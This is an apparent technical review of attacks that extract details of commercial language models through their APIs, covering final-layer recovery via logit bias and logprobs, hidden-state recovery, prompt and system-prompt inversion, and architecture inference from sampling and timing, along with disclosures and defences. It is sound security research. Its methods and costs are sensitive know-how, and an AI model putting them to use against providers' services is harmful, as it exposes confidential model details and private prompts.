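| A | (1, 0) | (3.21, 1.92) |
| B | (0, 1) | (5.36, −1.15) |
| C | (1, 1) | (8.57, 0.77) |
| D | (1, −1) | (−2.14, 3.07) |

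The recovered numbers look nothing like the originals, but the linear relations between the tokens' rows are intact. The row for C is still the sum of the rows for A and B, and the row for D is still their difference. Lengths and angles do change. The true rows for A and B are perpendicular, while the recovered rows are about 43 degrees apart. Interpretability researchers often use the angle between two tokens' vectors to judge how similarly a model treats them, and they couldn't do that with $WG$.

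An outsider who recovers $WG$ could use it to find a token that the model never ranks first. In the three-token model used earlier, the row for No, (1, 0), lies halfway between those for Yes, (1, 1), and Maybe, (1, −1). The logit for No is therefore always the average of the other two and can never be higher than both. The row for No is also the midpoint in $WG$, because the change of coordinates preserves midpoints. Finlayson and colleagues point out that finding such tokens previously seemed to require the weights, and that outsiders could use these tokens to provoke unexpected behaviour.

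### Why $G$ can't be removed

More prompts don't help to pin down $G$, because different models can produce identical outputs. Take any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $S$. A second model that has $WS^{-1}$ as its final layer and $Sh$ as its last hidden state gives the same logits:

$$(WS^{-1})(Sh) = Wh$$

To build such a model, one would multiply every sublayer's output weights by $S$, which transforms everything added to the residual stream, and its input weights by $S^{-1}$, which undoes the transformation before the sublayer processes its input. The two models would produce the same output for every prompt, so no API user could tell which one the provider was running.

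That construction leaves out normalisation, which rescales each vector according to its length. The vectors (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have length 5. If $S$ doubles the first entry, they become (10, 0) and (6, 4), with lengths of 10 and about 7.2. Normalisation then shrinks the first vector more than the second, and $S^{-1}$ can no longer restore the originals. Rotations and reflections don't change lengths, so $S^{-1}$ can still undo them. Carlini and colleagues prove that the second model exists for any rotation $S$ (with a further condition for models that use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average entry). In principle, an outsider could therefore recover $W$ up to a rotation, including all lengths and angles.

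With $d = 4096$, this would cut the unknown numbers in $G$ from 16.8 million to 8.4 million. But the outsider has to fit an ellipsoid to the logits, which is difficult in practice. Carlini and colleagues did this only for Pythia-14M, a very small model, and *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) calls it practically infeasible for sufficiently large models with current methods.

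As a shortcut, Finlayson and colleagues suggest assuming that all the token vectors have the same length and looking for a version of the matrix that satisfies this, but they did not test it. Carlini and colleagues suggest using the fact that providers often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits. Of the infinitely many candidates for $W$, only one should have entries that all fall on the permitted values. Finding it is computationally hard in general, although particular cases might be easier.

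### What the experiments recovered

Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on six open models, where they could check the recovered weights against the true ones. To measure the error, they found the change of coordinates that best aligned the recovered matrix with the real one and took the root mean square of the remaining differences.

| Model | True hidden size | Recovered size | Error in $W$ after alignment |
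|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 0.00005 |

For comparison, a randomly initialised matrix has an error of 0.02. Carlini and colleagues describe this as 100 to 500 times their own error, but the ratio calculated from the table ranges more widely, from about 33 for GPT-2 XL to about 670 for Pythia-1.4B.

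The large error on GPT-2 Small comes from the model itself. When Carlini and colleagues directly examined its final hidden states for 10,000 queries, they found only 757 distinct directions at the default precision. All 768 appeared at 64-bit precision, but about a dozen were so weak that ordinary rounding had hidden them. The method counts only the dimensions a model noticeably uses, which can be slightly fewer than it was built with.

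They then turned to five models on OpenAI's API, the only commercial models for which they had advance permission.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Error in $W$ | Cost of extracting $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | 0.0005 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | 0.0007 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not run | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | Not run | $2,000 (estimate) |
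| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | Not run | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right. It had never confirmed the sizes of the first three models, but it had since deprecated them, so publishing their sizes did no harm. At OpenAI's request, Carlini and colleagues withheld the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models. They also deleted the data they had collected.

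Carlini and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about how many final layers they extracted. According to the main text, the full extraction worked on all five models, but the results table marks it as not implemented for three of them, to protect the weights. In their blog post about the work, they mention only ada and babbage, which fits the table.

The singular values also showed whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the average entry from each hidden state, which removes one dimension, and a learned constant vector added afterwards usually restores it. Subtracting the average logit vector across all prompts removes that constant vector, so the measured dimension falls by one. With RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average entry, the measured dimension stays the same. The test gave the right answer for GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA, and it showed that ada and babbage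 use LayerNorm. Carlini and colleagues couldn't run it on GPT-3.5 because they had already deleted that data when they thought of the test.

Finlayson and colleagues published their own estimate of the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their method had found the exact size of several small Pythia models. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from the 0125 version, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They concluded that the hidden size was probably 4,096. They argued that developers traditionally choose powers of two and that faulty outputs can only push the count up. About 500 corrupted outputs could make 4,096 look like 4,600.

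This guess is reasonable but weaker than the other results. Babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536 and GPT-2 XL has one of 1,600, so OpenAI hasn't always used powers of two. Hidden sizes are usually multiples of some power of two, though, which is why *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rounds its estimates to multiples of 128. One such multiple, 4,608, falls inside the range that Finlayson and colleagues measured, so it would not require any outputs to have been corrupted.

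### Why the method stops at one layer

The argument so far depends on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication. The layers before it contain nonlinear functions, and counting dimensions after a nonlinear step doesn't show how many there were before it. Suppose a layer receives a single number $x$ and returns two numbers, $x$ and $-x$, with any negative value replaced by zero. An input of 1 gives (1, 0) and an input of −1 gives (0, 1). These outputs are linearly independent, so their rank is 2 even though the layer received only one number.

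Researchers have extracted all the weights of some small networks, mostly by making tiny changes to the input and finding where the output's slope changes abruptly. Carlini and colleagues give several reasons why this doesn't work on commercial language models. Users can only send whole tokens, so they can't make tiny changes to the input. The models are also far larger, contain attention and normalisation, and use activation functions whose slope changes smoothly. Finally, the API returns numbers with limited precision.

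In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) dealt with the activation functions, studying the MLP blocks of small image-recognition transformers. They estimated how the output curves as the input changes, and used this to recover the directions of the rows in the block's first weight matrix. The recovered directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.94 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. They then fitted the remaining weights, and the resulting replacement blocks left more than 92% of the model's predictions unchanged.

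Their method requires feeding chosen vectors directly into one block and reading its raw output, which no ordinary text API allows. They suggest that such access might arise when a provider splits a model across several machines. The method is also hard to scale, because measuring the curvature at each point takes $2d^2 + 1$ queries, where $d$ is the block's input size. That was 8,193 queries per point for their models, but it would be 33.6 million for a block with 4,096 inputs.

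Other recent work is further from practical extraction. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies theoretically how attention weights could be recovered from a model's outputs. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) reports that logits over whole sequences of tokens also have a low-rank structure, beyond the limit imposed by the final layer. This finding describes regularities in a model's behaviour but does not identify the weights that produce them.

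The final layer is also a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, $W$ has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million of the model's 6.7 billion parameters (roughly 2%). In LLaMA 65B the share is only 0.4%. $W$ converts the last hidden state into token scores, but the layers that compute that state from the prompt remain unknown. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, but thought that it might help with other attacks and that the hidden size it reveals gives some indication of how large the whole model is.

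### What the defences cost users

Providers have several ways to prevent the extraction or make it more expensive. Most of those below come from Carlini and colleagues.

| Defence | Effect on extraction | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Blocks the known methods | Developers can't steer the model towards or away from particular tokens |
| Offer a list of banned tokens instead | Blocks the known methods | Developers can ban tokens but not favour them |
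| Stop users combining logit bias with logprobs | Makes it about 10 times as expensive | Users can't look up the logprobs of unlikely tokens |
| Limit biased requests for each prompt | Hides sizes below a chosen threshold | The provider has to track requests across all users, which is a privacy risk |
| Look for suspicious patterns of requests | Uncertain, since attackers have often evaded similar systems | The provider has to monitor its users' requests |
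| Add fake dimensions to the final layer | Makes the model look wider than it is | Slight random changes to the outputs |
| Change the architecture | Removes the low-rank pattern | The developer has to train a new model |

Changing the architecture is the most thorough option, but one version of it is hardly practical. It would replace the final layer with two layers and a nonlinear function between them, and the middle would have to be wider than the vocabulary for the pattern to disappear. With 100,000 tokens, the last matrix alone would have more than 10 billion entries, more than the whole of LLaMA 7B. Finlayson and colleagues point instead to existing designs that avoid the bottleneck, such as byte-level models, which need only a few hundred output scores. According to *Lost in Backpropagation*, the bottleneck also distorts the training signal that passes back through the final layer,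 which may give developers a separate reason to consider a change.

Carlini and colleagues thought of the basic attack in 2020 but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies that December. Google restricted the combination of logit bias and logprobs after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. Anthropic did not need to change its API because it had never offered logit bias.

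OpenAI's change also broke ordinary uses of the setting. One developer had been adding a bias of 100 to a few tokens so that the list would show only those tokens, and asked for a workaround in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*.

The change made extraction harder but not impossible, because searches that don't need logprobs can still work wherever an API accepts logit bias. Ellis and colleagues write that most commercial providers no longer accept it, though OpenAI's chat reference still lists the setting. For a model with a hidden size of 4,096, the best search described earlier would need about 62 million requests just to find that size, assuming the search is precise enough and noise from the server doesn't hide the drop in the singular values.

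### Why simple noise doesn't help

A provider could also add noise to the logits. Small amounts have little effect on the attack. Carlini and colleagues stored the weights of LLaMA 7B at 8-bit and then 4-bit precision, which introduces rounding errors throughout the model, and still recovered the same hidden size with the same number of prompts. Larger amounts of noise make the logprobs less useful to everyone.

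Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, explain why several obvious kinds of noise fail even when they are large:

- If the noise is different on every request, the outsider can repeat each prompt and average the results. In their tests this began to work at around 40 repetitions.
- If the provider always adds the same vector, the rank rises by one at most.
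- Multiplying a whole logit vector by a random number makes the outputs much worse but leaves the vector in the same subspace, so the rank doesn't change.
- Sorting the noise so that the highest-scoring token gets the largest value, and so on down the list, preserves the order of the tokens. But the order itself depends on the hidden state. When they analysed only the sorted noise for Mistral-7B, without the logits, it still revealed the model's hidden size.

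Boyle and colleagues propose generating the noise from the last hidden state and a secret key. Repeating a prompt then gives the same noise, so averaging the responses doesn't remove it, while different prompts get noise that looks unrelated. Before adding the noise, the provider applies a function that changes the logits' values but not their order, which helps keep the most likely tokens ranked highest. They report that a version with Gaussian noise withstood every attack they considered and kept output quality high.

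This defence would also hinder interpretability. The model would generate its tokens from the altered logits, so the logprobs could still describe its behaviour correctly. But the log-odds between two tokens would no longer measure the hidden state along a fixed direction, so researchers would lose one of the few direct measurements of a closed model's internals that an API can provide.

### Security flaw or aid to accountability

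The two groups disagree about what providers should have done. Carlini and colleagues treat the leak as a security flaw. Most people in the field, including some of the team, had thought it impractical to extract exact weights from a commercial model. They wanted to show that it could be done and that a seemingly harmless setting such as logit bias can determine whether an attack works. They leave open whether it threatens developers any more than distillation, in which a competitor trains a new model on the original's outputs.

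Finlayson and colleagues call the leak a feature that providers may want to keep. The subspace that holds a model's logits is distinctive enough to identify the model, so customers could use it to detect unannounced updates or to catch a company selling someone else's open model under its own name. They argue the risk to the provider is small, because a competitor who learns the hidden size can't reproduce the final layer's parameters or improve its own model.

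That last claim is too strong, since Carlini and colleagues did recover the final layer of two models up to a change of coordinates. But about 98% of a model like LLaMA 7B remains out of reach, so Finlayson and colleagues seem right that the loss to the provider is modest. The restrictions stopped outside researchers from reading the logprob of any token they choose in a single request, which was useful. OpenAI and Google nevertheless treated the leak as a security problem. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security in hosted AI models, does too, and cites the leak as evidence that an interface's design determines how well a model's details stay private.

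Nobody appears to have published another extraction of a commercial model's final layer since the two in 2024. In July 2026 Ellis and colleagues listed earlier methods for inferring the architecture of models behind commercial APIs, and only those two recovered a hidden size. The November 2026 review of hosted models cites the same two. Chen and Gong more recently reconstructed a tiny open model.

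## Working back from outputs to the last hidden state

The final projection layer is the same for every prompt, so recovering it doesn't show how the model handled a particular prompt. The last hidden state does vary with the prompt, and an outsider who has $WG$, the final layer in unknown coordinates, can calculate that state from the model's outputs. The calculated state is also in unknown coordinates.

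### Solving for the state

Multiplying by $G$ and then by its inverse changes nothing, so the logits can be written as

$$Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h) = (WG)s, \qquad s = G^{-1}h$$

The outsider has $WG$ and can measure logits. The only unknown is $s$, a vector of $d$ numbers. Each logit provides one equation, so $d$ suitable logits are enough to solve for $s$.

Take the four-token model from the previous section and a new prompt with the hidden state $h = (2, 1)$, which the outsider can't see. As before, the outsider measures logits relative to token A. The gap is −1 for B and 1 for C. Subtracting A's recovered row from those of B and C gives two equations:

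$$2.15\,s_1 - 3.07\,s_2 = -1, \qquad 5.36\,s_1 - 1.15\,s_2 = 1$$

The solution is $s = (0.302, 0.537)$. The outsider can then calculate that D's logit is 1 below A's without measuring it.

C and D would have been a bad choice of tokens because their true rows relative to A are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the second measurement would only have repeated the first. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) got better results from $d + 100$ random tokens than from the first $d$ in the vocabulary, probably because some of the first $d$ had almost linearly dependent rows.

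They also prove that this step doesn't require $WG$, because the log-odds of $d$ tokens against one reference token are already a linear transformation of $h$. In the example, the measured pair (−1, 1) is the hidden state in different coordinates. The outsider needs $WG$ only to calculate the rest of the distribution from that pair.

Recovering one hidden state with $d = 4096$ takes 4,097 logprobs, which required 800 to 1,000 calls under OpenAI's old interface. The 20 logprobs that GPT-4.1 still returns provide only 19 equations, too few to solve for a vector with thousands of entries.

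### What a linear probe can read from outside

A linear probe multiplies the hidden state by a vector of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and uses the result as a score for some property. Since $h = Gs$,

$$w^\top h + b = (G^\top w)^\top s + b$$

A probe on $s$ with the weights $G^\top w$ therefore gives every prompt the same score as the original probe on $h$. With $w = (1, 2)$ and $b = 0$, the original probe gives the example prompt a score of 4, and so does the probe on $s$, whose weights are (13.93, −0.38). The outsider can find the new weights by training on labelled examples, without knowing $G$ or $w$. For instance, to test whether the last hidden state encodes the truth of a statement, a researcher could recover $s$ for a few thousand true and false statements and train a classifier on the recovered vectors.

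The result would not depend on which weights the provider is running. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) presents a theorem that two models of this kind with identical output distributions have hidden states related by an invertible linear map. The proof in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) requires that some set of prompts produce $d$ linearly independent states. Under that condition, if a linear probe can read a property from one model's hidden states, a linear probe can also read it from those of any other such model with the same output distribution.

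A probe with 4,096 inputs can fit almost any labelling of 4,096 examples, including a random one, so researchers usually add an L2 penalty during training to discourage large weights. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that this penalty breaks the exact match between the two probes. In the example, the squared weights add up to 5 for the original probe and about 194 for its counterpart, so the counterpart would incur a much larger penalty.

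The outsider can avoid this by first whitening the states, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. If someone with access to the weights whitened $h$ in the same way, the two sets of states would differ only by a rotation or reflection. Neither changes the L2 penalty, so both people would get equivalent probes.

Recovering 5,000 states would have taken 5.1 million calls. At early 2024 prices, which Finlayson and colleagues estimated at about $5 per million calls, this would have cost about $26. That price is for single-token prompts, and full sentences would have cost several times more.

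### What the unknown coordinates distort

Many other interpretability tools rely on distances and angles, which $G$ changes. In the previous section's example, the true hidden states for prompts 1, 2 and 3 were (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 5). Prompt 1 is 2.2 away from prompt 2 and 3.2 away from prompt 3. In the recovered coordinates, these distances are 1.0 and 0.6, so prompt 1's nearest neighbour changes from prompt 2 to prompt 3.

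Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured this effect in two small image classifiers by applying an invertible transformation to the hidden states and its inverse to the next layer, which left every prediction unchanged. In the network that recognised handwritten digits, the cosine similarity between pairs of states changed by 0.13 on average. The sets of ten nearest neighbours before and after had a Jaccard overlap of 0.72, which is the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members across both sets. That corresponds to about 8.4 shared neighbours out of ten, so the share that changed is nearer 16% than the 28% Cain gives. The size of the effect also depends on the transformation, and nobody knows how strongly $G$ would distort a commercial language model.

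The table shows what an outsider can trust. Most of it follows the audit by Yao and colleagues.

| Measurement | $G$ unknown | $G$ narrowed to an unknown rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Score from a linear probe trained without a penalty | Same as on $h$ | Same |
| Number of dimensions that a set of states spans | Same | Same |
| Canonical correlation, which compares two sets of states through their best-matching linear combinations | Same | Same |
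| Score from a probe trained with an L2 penalty | Different | Same |
| Distances, angles and nearest neighbours | Different | Same |
| Share of the variation along the main directions | Different | Same |
| Reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder | Different | Same |
| Value of a single entry in the state | Different | Different |

Researchers often represent a concept as a direction, computed as the difference between the average states of two groups of prompts, such as true and false statements. The outsider's version of that difference is the original multiplied by $G^{-1}$, whereas probe weights are multiplied by $G^\top$. Both are lists of $d$ numbers, but the angle between them in the recovered coordinates is meaningless. If a developer published a direction for refusing requests as a list of numbers, an outsider could not locate it in $s$, even knowing that $G$ is a rotation,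 because they would not know which one. They would have to find the direction again from examples.

Narrowing $G$ that far takes a lot of money and computation. Normalisation places the hidden states on a sphere, and $W$ stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, whose shape determines $G$ except for a rotation. Fitting the ellipsoid takes about $d^2/2$ outputs. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* estimates that a model the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo would need 10.8 million outputs, costing about $151,000. The fitting time grows as $d^6$, and extrapolating from small cases suggests that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on the 64 processors used in the tests. The method was demonstrated in that paper on a model with a hidden size of 64.

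There is a cheaper option for researchers willing to use a different measure of similarity. The causal inner product, which *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Park and colleagues, compares two tokens' rows $u$ and $u'$ after correcting for $\Sigma$, the covariance of all the rows of $W$. If the outsider calculates it from $WG$, the unknown matrix cancels:

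$$(G^\top u)^\top (G^\top \Sigma G)^{-1} (G^\top u') = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u'$$

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses this measure to test whether concepts are separable, and takes values near zero as a sign that they are. An outsider with $WG$ could run the same calculation. The corresponding measure for two hidden states, $h^\top \Sigma h'$, is the covariance of their logit vectors across the vocabulary. Researchers disagree about how to interpret values near zero. Yao and colleagues cite an argument by Golechha and colleagues that directions in high-dimensional spaces are often almost perpendicular anyway, and that whitening can make them so.

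Someone with the weights has a milder version of the same problem. Many models multiply each entry of the normalised vector by a learned scale before applying $W$. A developer could double one of these scales and halve the matching column of $W$ without affecting any output, but this would change the angles between last hidden states. So even the true angles depend partly on an arbitrary choice of how to divide the scaling between the learned scales and $W$.

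### Why the state adds nothing to the full distribution

The outsider calculates $s$ from the output probabilities, and can calculate all the probabilities from $s$ and $WG$. The probabilities and $s$ determine each other as long as $W$ still has rank $d$ after the reference token's row is subtracted. The state is therefore a compressed copy of the distribution, with 4,096 numbers instead of 100,000.

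A probe on $s$ is therefore also a weighted sum of log-odds. In the example, the score of 4 from the weights (1, 2) equals three times the log-odds of C over A, minus the log-odds of B over A, or 3 × 1 − (−1) = 4. The probe shows that the output scores carry information about a property, but not which layer computed that information or whether the model used it for anything beyond those scores.

The recovered state is also only for the position where the model is about to predict a token. In GPT-style models, later text can't affect earlier positions, so an outsider can get the state at the tenth token of a prompt by cutting the prompt off there. Getting the state at every token of a 100-token prompt this way takes 100 recoveries, or about 102,000 calls at four logprobs per call. OpenAI's old combination of echo and logprobs would have covered every position at once.

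Chat interfaces also add tokens around the user's message. Carlini and colleagues counted seven extra tokens per request for GPT-3.5 Turbo. An outsider who cut the message off at the intended token would recover the state after any closing markers instead of the state at that token.

An outsider also cannot overwrite a state. This matters less for the last hidden state, because the model uses it only to calculate the next token's logits. Changing it would only change those logits, which a logit bias can already do for a limited number of tokens. Activation patching and steering are informative mainly at earlier layers, where the rest of the network still has to process the altered state, and $s$ gives no access to those layers.

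### Reconstructing a prompt from the outputs

The last hidden state is used to predict one token, but it keeps a surprising amount of information about the prompt. Morris and colleagues first tested this by replacing one word with a synonym in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts. They compared the next-token distributions for the original and edited texts at increasing distances from the change. The usual measure of difference, which gives most weight to likely tokens, could fall to zero while many bits in the stored probabilities still differed, mainly because of small changes among unlikely tokens.

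"Language Model Inversion" reconstructs a hidden prompt from a model's output probabilities, a task it calls inversion. It divides the 32,000 log-probabilities from Llama 2 7B into 42 pieces, passes each through a small network, and feeds the results to T5-base, a language model with 222 million parameters trained to write out the original prompt. The training data came from a collection of 2.33 million instructions, with a limit of 64 tokens per prompt.

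The inverter exactly reconstructed 27% of held-out prompts from the same collection for the base model and 23% for the chat version. The errors were often in names. In one case, the inverter recovered the form of a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* but replaced the book with *The Catcher in the Rye*. An inverter that received only sampled text from the chat model reconstructed no prompts exactly.

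Nazir and colleagues replaced the full distribution with the compact version described above, a list of $d + 100$ log-odds. An extra layer adapts these vectors to T5's input size. Because each vector is much smaller, the inverter can accept the states from many successive steps of the model's reply. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they calculate that 21 steps would need fewer logprobs than a single full distribution.

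The table gives the percentage of prompts that each inverter reconstructed exactly from Llama 2 7B Chat. The last two columns are for kinds of prompt that were not in the training data.

| Input to the inverter | Held-out instructions | Code prompts | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution, one step | 17.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Full distribution, one step, version tuned for this model | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
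| Compact vector, one step | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Generated text only (Zhang and colleagues' method) | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| Compact vectors, 64 steps | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

For the base model, the one-step results were almost identical, at 26.6% for the full distribution and 27.0% for the compact vector, as would be expected from two inputs that contain the same information.

The one-step results are the best evidence of what a single state carries. The much higher figures for 64 steps are partly due to the model repeating or paraphrasing its prompt. In one case, the inverter recovered the word "afraid" only once the model had written "fear". Repetition doesn't explain the whole increase, though, because in the same example the output "have" helped the inverter recover "felt".

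Even the one-step figures partly reflect the inverter's training on millions of similar prompts, which let it fill gaps with likely wording. Its accuracy therefore fell from 24% to 3% on code and 1.5% on Anthropic's prompts. But a failure to reconstruct a prompt doesn't prove that the information was missing, since a better inverter might recover it. The inverters are also nonlinear, so a linear probe might not be able to read the same facts even when an inverter can.

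System prompts, the hidden instructions that a company places before a user's message, were much harder to recover. Nazir and colleagues' inverter scored only 8 to 11 out of 100 on two collections of them, compared with 79 on ordinary instructions, using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. The inverter also transferred poorly to other models. One trained on Llama 2 7B Chat did worse on Mistral 7B than the method that uses only generated text.

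To protect prompts, Morris and colleagues recommend returning only text and fixing the temperature at 0. That isn't enough if the API still accepts logit bias, because their own search can then recover the probabilities.

### The missing test on a commercial model

Nobody appears to have published a study that used hidden states recovered from a commercial API to train a probe. Nazir and colleagues come closest, but they worked with Llama models whose weights they had. Carlini and colleagues extracted layers but left further uses of them to future work, and the interface that made such an experiment cheap is no longer available.

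The experiment may still be possible on a model that accepts logit bias and can answer without hidden reasoning. A probe can use the log-odds directly, so the researcher could skip extracting $WG$ and would need only a rough upper limit on the hidden size. The best search that relies on text alone would take about 76 million requests for 5,000 labelled prompts at $d = 4096$, plus any repeats needed to average out server noise.

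## Inferring a served model's size, precision and identity

NightVision (Ellis et al., July 2026) estimates a model's hidden size, depth (number of layers) and parameter count using only the logprob of each generated token and the time the API takes to reply. Every earlier method for measuring a commercial model's hidden size relied on logit bias, which most providers have dropped or restricted.

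### Estimating the hidden size from sampled tokens

Counting dimensions requires logprobs for the same tokens under every prompt, but an API may return a logprob only for the token it generates. In that case, Ellis and colleagues sample each prompt many times and look for tokens that come up under all the prompts. They call this method common-set prompting.

Suppose a user samples four prompts from a model with four tokens and sees these:

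| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | Seen | Seen | – | Seen |
| Prompt 2 | Seen | Seen | Seen | – |
| Prompt 3 | Seen | Seen | – | Seen |
| Prompt 4 | Seen | Seen | – | Seen |

Only tokens A and B appeared under every prompt. The user can get a larger set of tokens by repeatedly dropping the row or column with the highest share of missing entries. Here, that means dropping column C, which is missing three of its four entries, and then prompt 2, which lacks one of the three remaining tokens. This leaves a complete table of three prompts and three tokens.

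For a real model, the complete table needs more than $d$ prompts and more than $d$ tokens. Ordinary prompts don't work because the model would keep generating the same few tokens. Ellis and colleagues search for strings of five random characters, drawn from emoji, Braille, Hebrew and other sets, that spread the next-token probabilities as evenly as possible. They keep 20,000 strings and sample each one up to a million times at a temperature of 2. For one such prompt, the 100 likeliest tokens held 68% of the probability at the normal temperature and only 14% at a temperature of 2.

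The user then looks for the number of dimensions, as in the 2024 attacks, but the singular values decline smoothly into the rounding noise instead of dropping sharply after the $d$-th. NightVision takes the squares of the singular values and applies the arctangent function to flatten the largest ones. It then finds the range where the flattened curve turns downwards, picks the point of sharpest bend within it and rounds up to a multiple of 128. For OLMo 3 7B, the range ran from 3,585 to 4,730, and the sharpest bend was within a few dimensions of the true size, 4,096.

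Across 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters, the estimated hidden size was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. The error averaged 9% for mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their weights for each token. The worst errors, on some Llama, Granite and Qwen models, were between 49% and 64%. Ellis and colleagues suspect they took too few samples from these models. For Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, even the largest number of samples did not reveal all of its dimensions.

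### Estimating depth and parameter count from response times

Before a model generates its first token, it has to process the whole prompt. Attention compares each token with the earlier ones, so with long prompts the time grows with the square of the prompt length $\ell$. Ellis and colleagues model the response time of a network with $L$ layers as

$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha$$

They first fit $\beta$ and $\alpha$ to open models whose depth and hidden size they know. They then time the target model on prompts of different lengths, insert the estimated $d$ and solve for $L$. To get the parameter count $P$, they assume that the model has the same proportions as Llama 3 8B, which gives

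$$P \approx 2vd + 13Ld^2$$

Llama 3 8B has $v = 128{,}256$, $d = 4096$ and $L = 32$, and the formula correctly gives 8.03 billion parameters. If the estimate of $d$ were 23% too low, the timing equation would give about 42 layers instead of 32. The parameter count would then be 6.2 billion, which is also 23% too low.

Given an accurate hidden size, Ellis and colleagues misestimated depth and parameter count by about 53% on average for models above 3 billion parameters. The error was often above 100% for smaller models, because attention does not dominate their response time. When Ellis and colleagues used their own estimates of the hidden size, the average errors for the larger models were about 40% for hidden size, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. The depth error may have been lower because underestimating the hidden size raises the depth estimate, which can offset an underestimate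 of depth.

All these tests used models that Ellis and colleagues ran themselves. A commercial provider's response time also depends on its chips, its network and how many requests it processes together. Even in these tests, the Qwen 3.5 models needed a different $\beta$ from the rest, so it would help an outsider to know the model's family first.

### What NightVision would cost

Ellis and colleagues needed more than $2 \times 10^{11}$ tokens for models with billions of parameters. Each sample uses about 40 tokens, one of them output, so that is around 5 billion samples. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, give average prices of $0.38 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens for the endpoints they monitored early in the year. At those prices, $2 \times 10^{11}$ tokens would cost about $80,000, and the largest budget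 in the tests, $8 \times 10^{11}$ tokens, about $320,000.

The $80,000 estimate includes the price of the prompt for every sample. If an API generated 128 completions per request and billed for the prompt only once, the estimate would fall to less than $7,000. NightVision still uses 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the attack with logit bias.

The bigger obstacle is that Claude, GPT-6 Astra and the newest Gemini models return no logprobs, while Ellis and colleagues assume that a modern API returns at least one per generated token. Without logprobs, NightVision can't estimate these models' hidden size. The timing equation alone gives only the product of depth and hidden size.

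### Identifying the number format from 20 logprobs

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, showed how to work out from a single request the number format in which a model stores its logits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, covers the same range as the 32-bit FP32 but keeps 7 binary digits after the leading 1 instead of 23. It has only 65,536 possible values, and those between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart.

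Logprobs don't show these steps directly, because the server subtracts the shared constant $C$ from every logit, and $C$ is an FP32 number. But only 65,536 values are possible for the first logit, and each implies one value of $C$. The outsider adds each candidate $C$ to the other 19 logprobs and checks whether all the results are BF16 numbers, within a small tolerance for rounding. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which $C = 3.137399$ works:

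| Token | Returned logprob | Recovered logit |
|---|---|---|
| Line break | −1.012399 | 2.125 |
| I | −2.371774 | 0.765625 |
| Space | −2.828806 | 0.30859375 |
| You | −3.793649 | −0.65625 |
| It | −4.059275 | −0.921875 |

The search identifies the format but not necessarily $C$, because other constants can also work. For example, adding 1/64 to all five logits gives another set of valid BF16 numbers. Chen and Gong's rounding attack finds $C$, but it requires logit bias.

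The outsider tests the coarsest formats first and concludes that the logits are FP32 if nothing else fits. The search takes milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues tested it on GPT-Neo 125M by rounding the model's logits to known formats. They report that the search confused one 8-bit format with a similar one in 11% of that format's cases, which more prompts would usually resolve.

They then sent 100 prompts to each of ten commercial models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini 2.0 models appeared to use FP32 logits. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions appeared to use BF16, with 97% to 100% of prompts agreeing.

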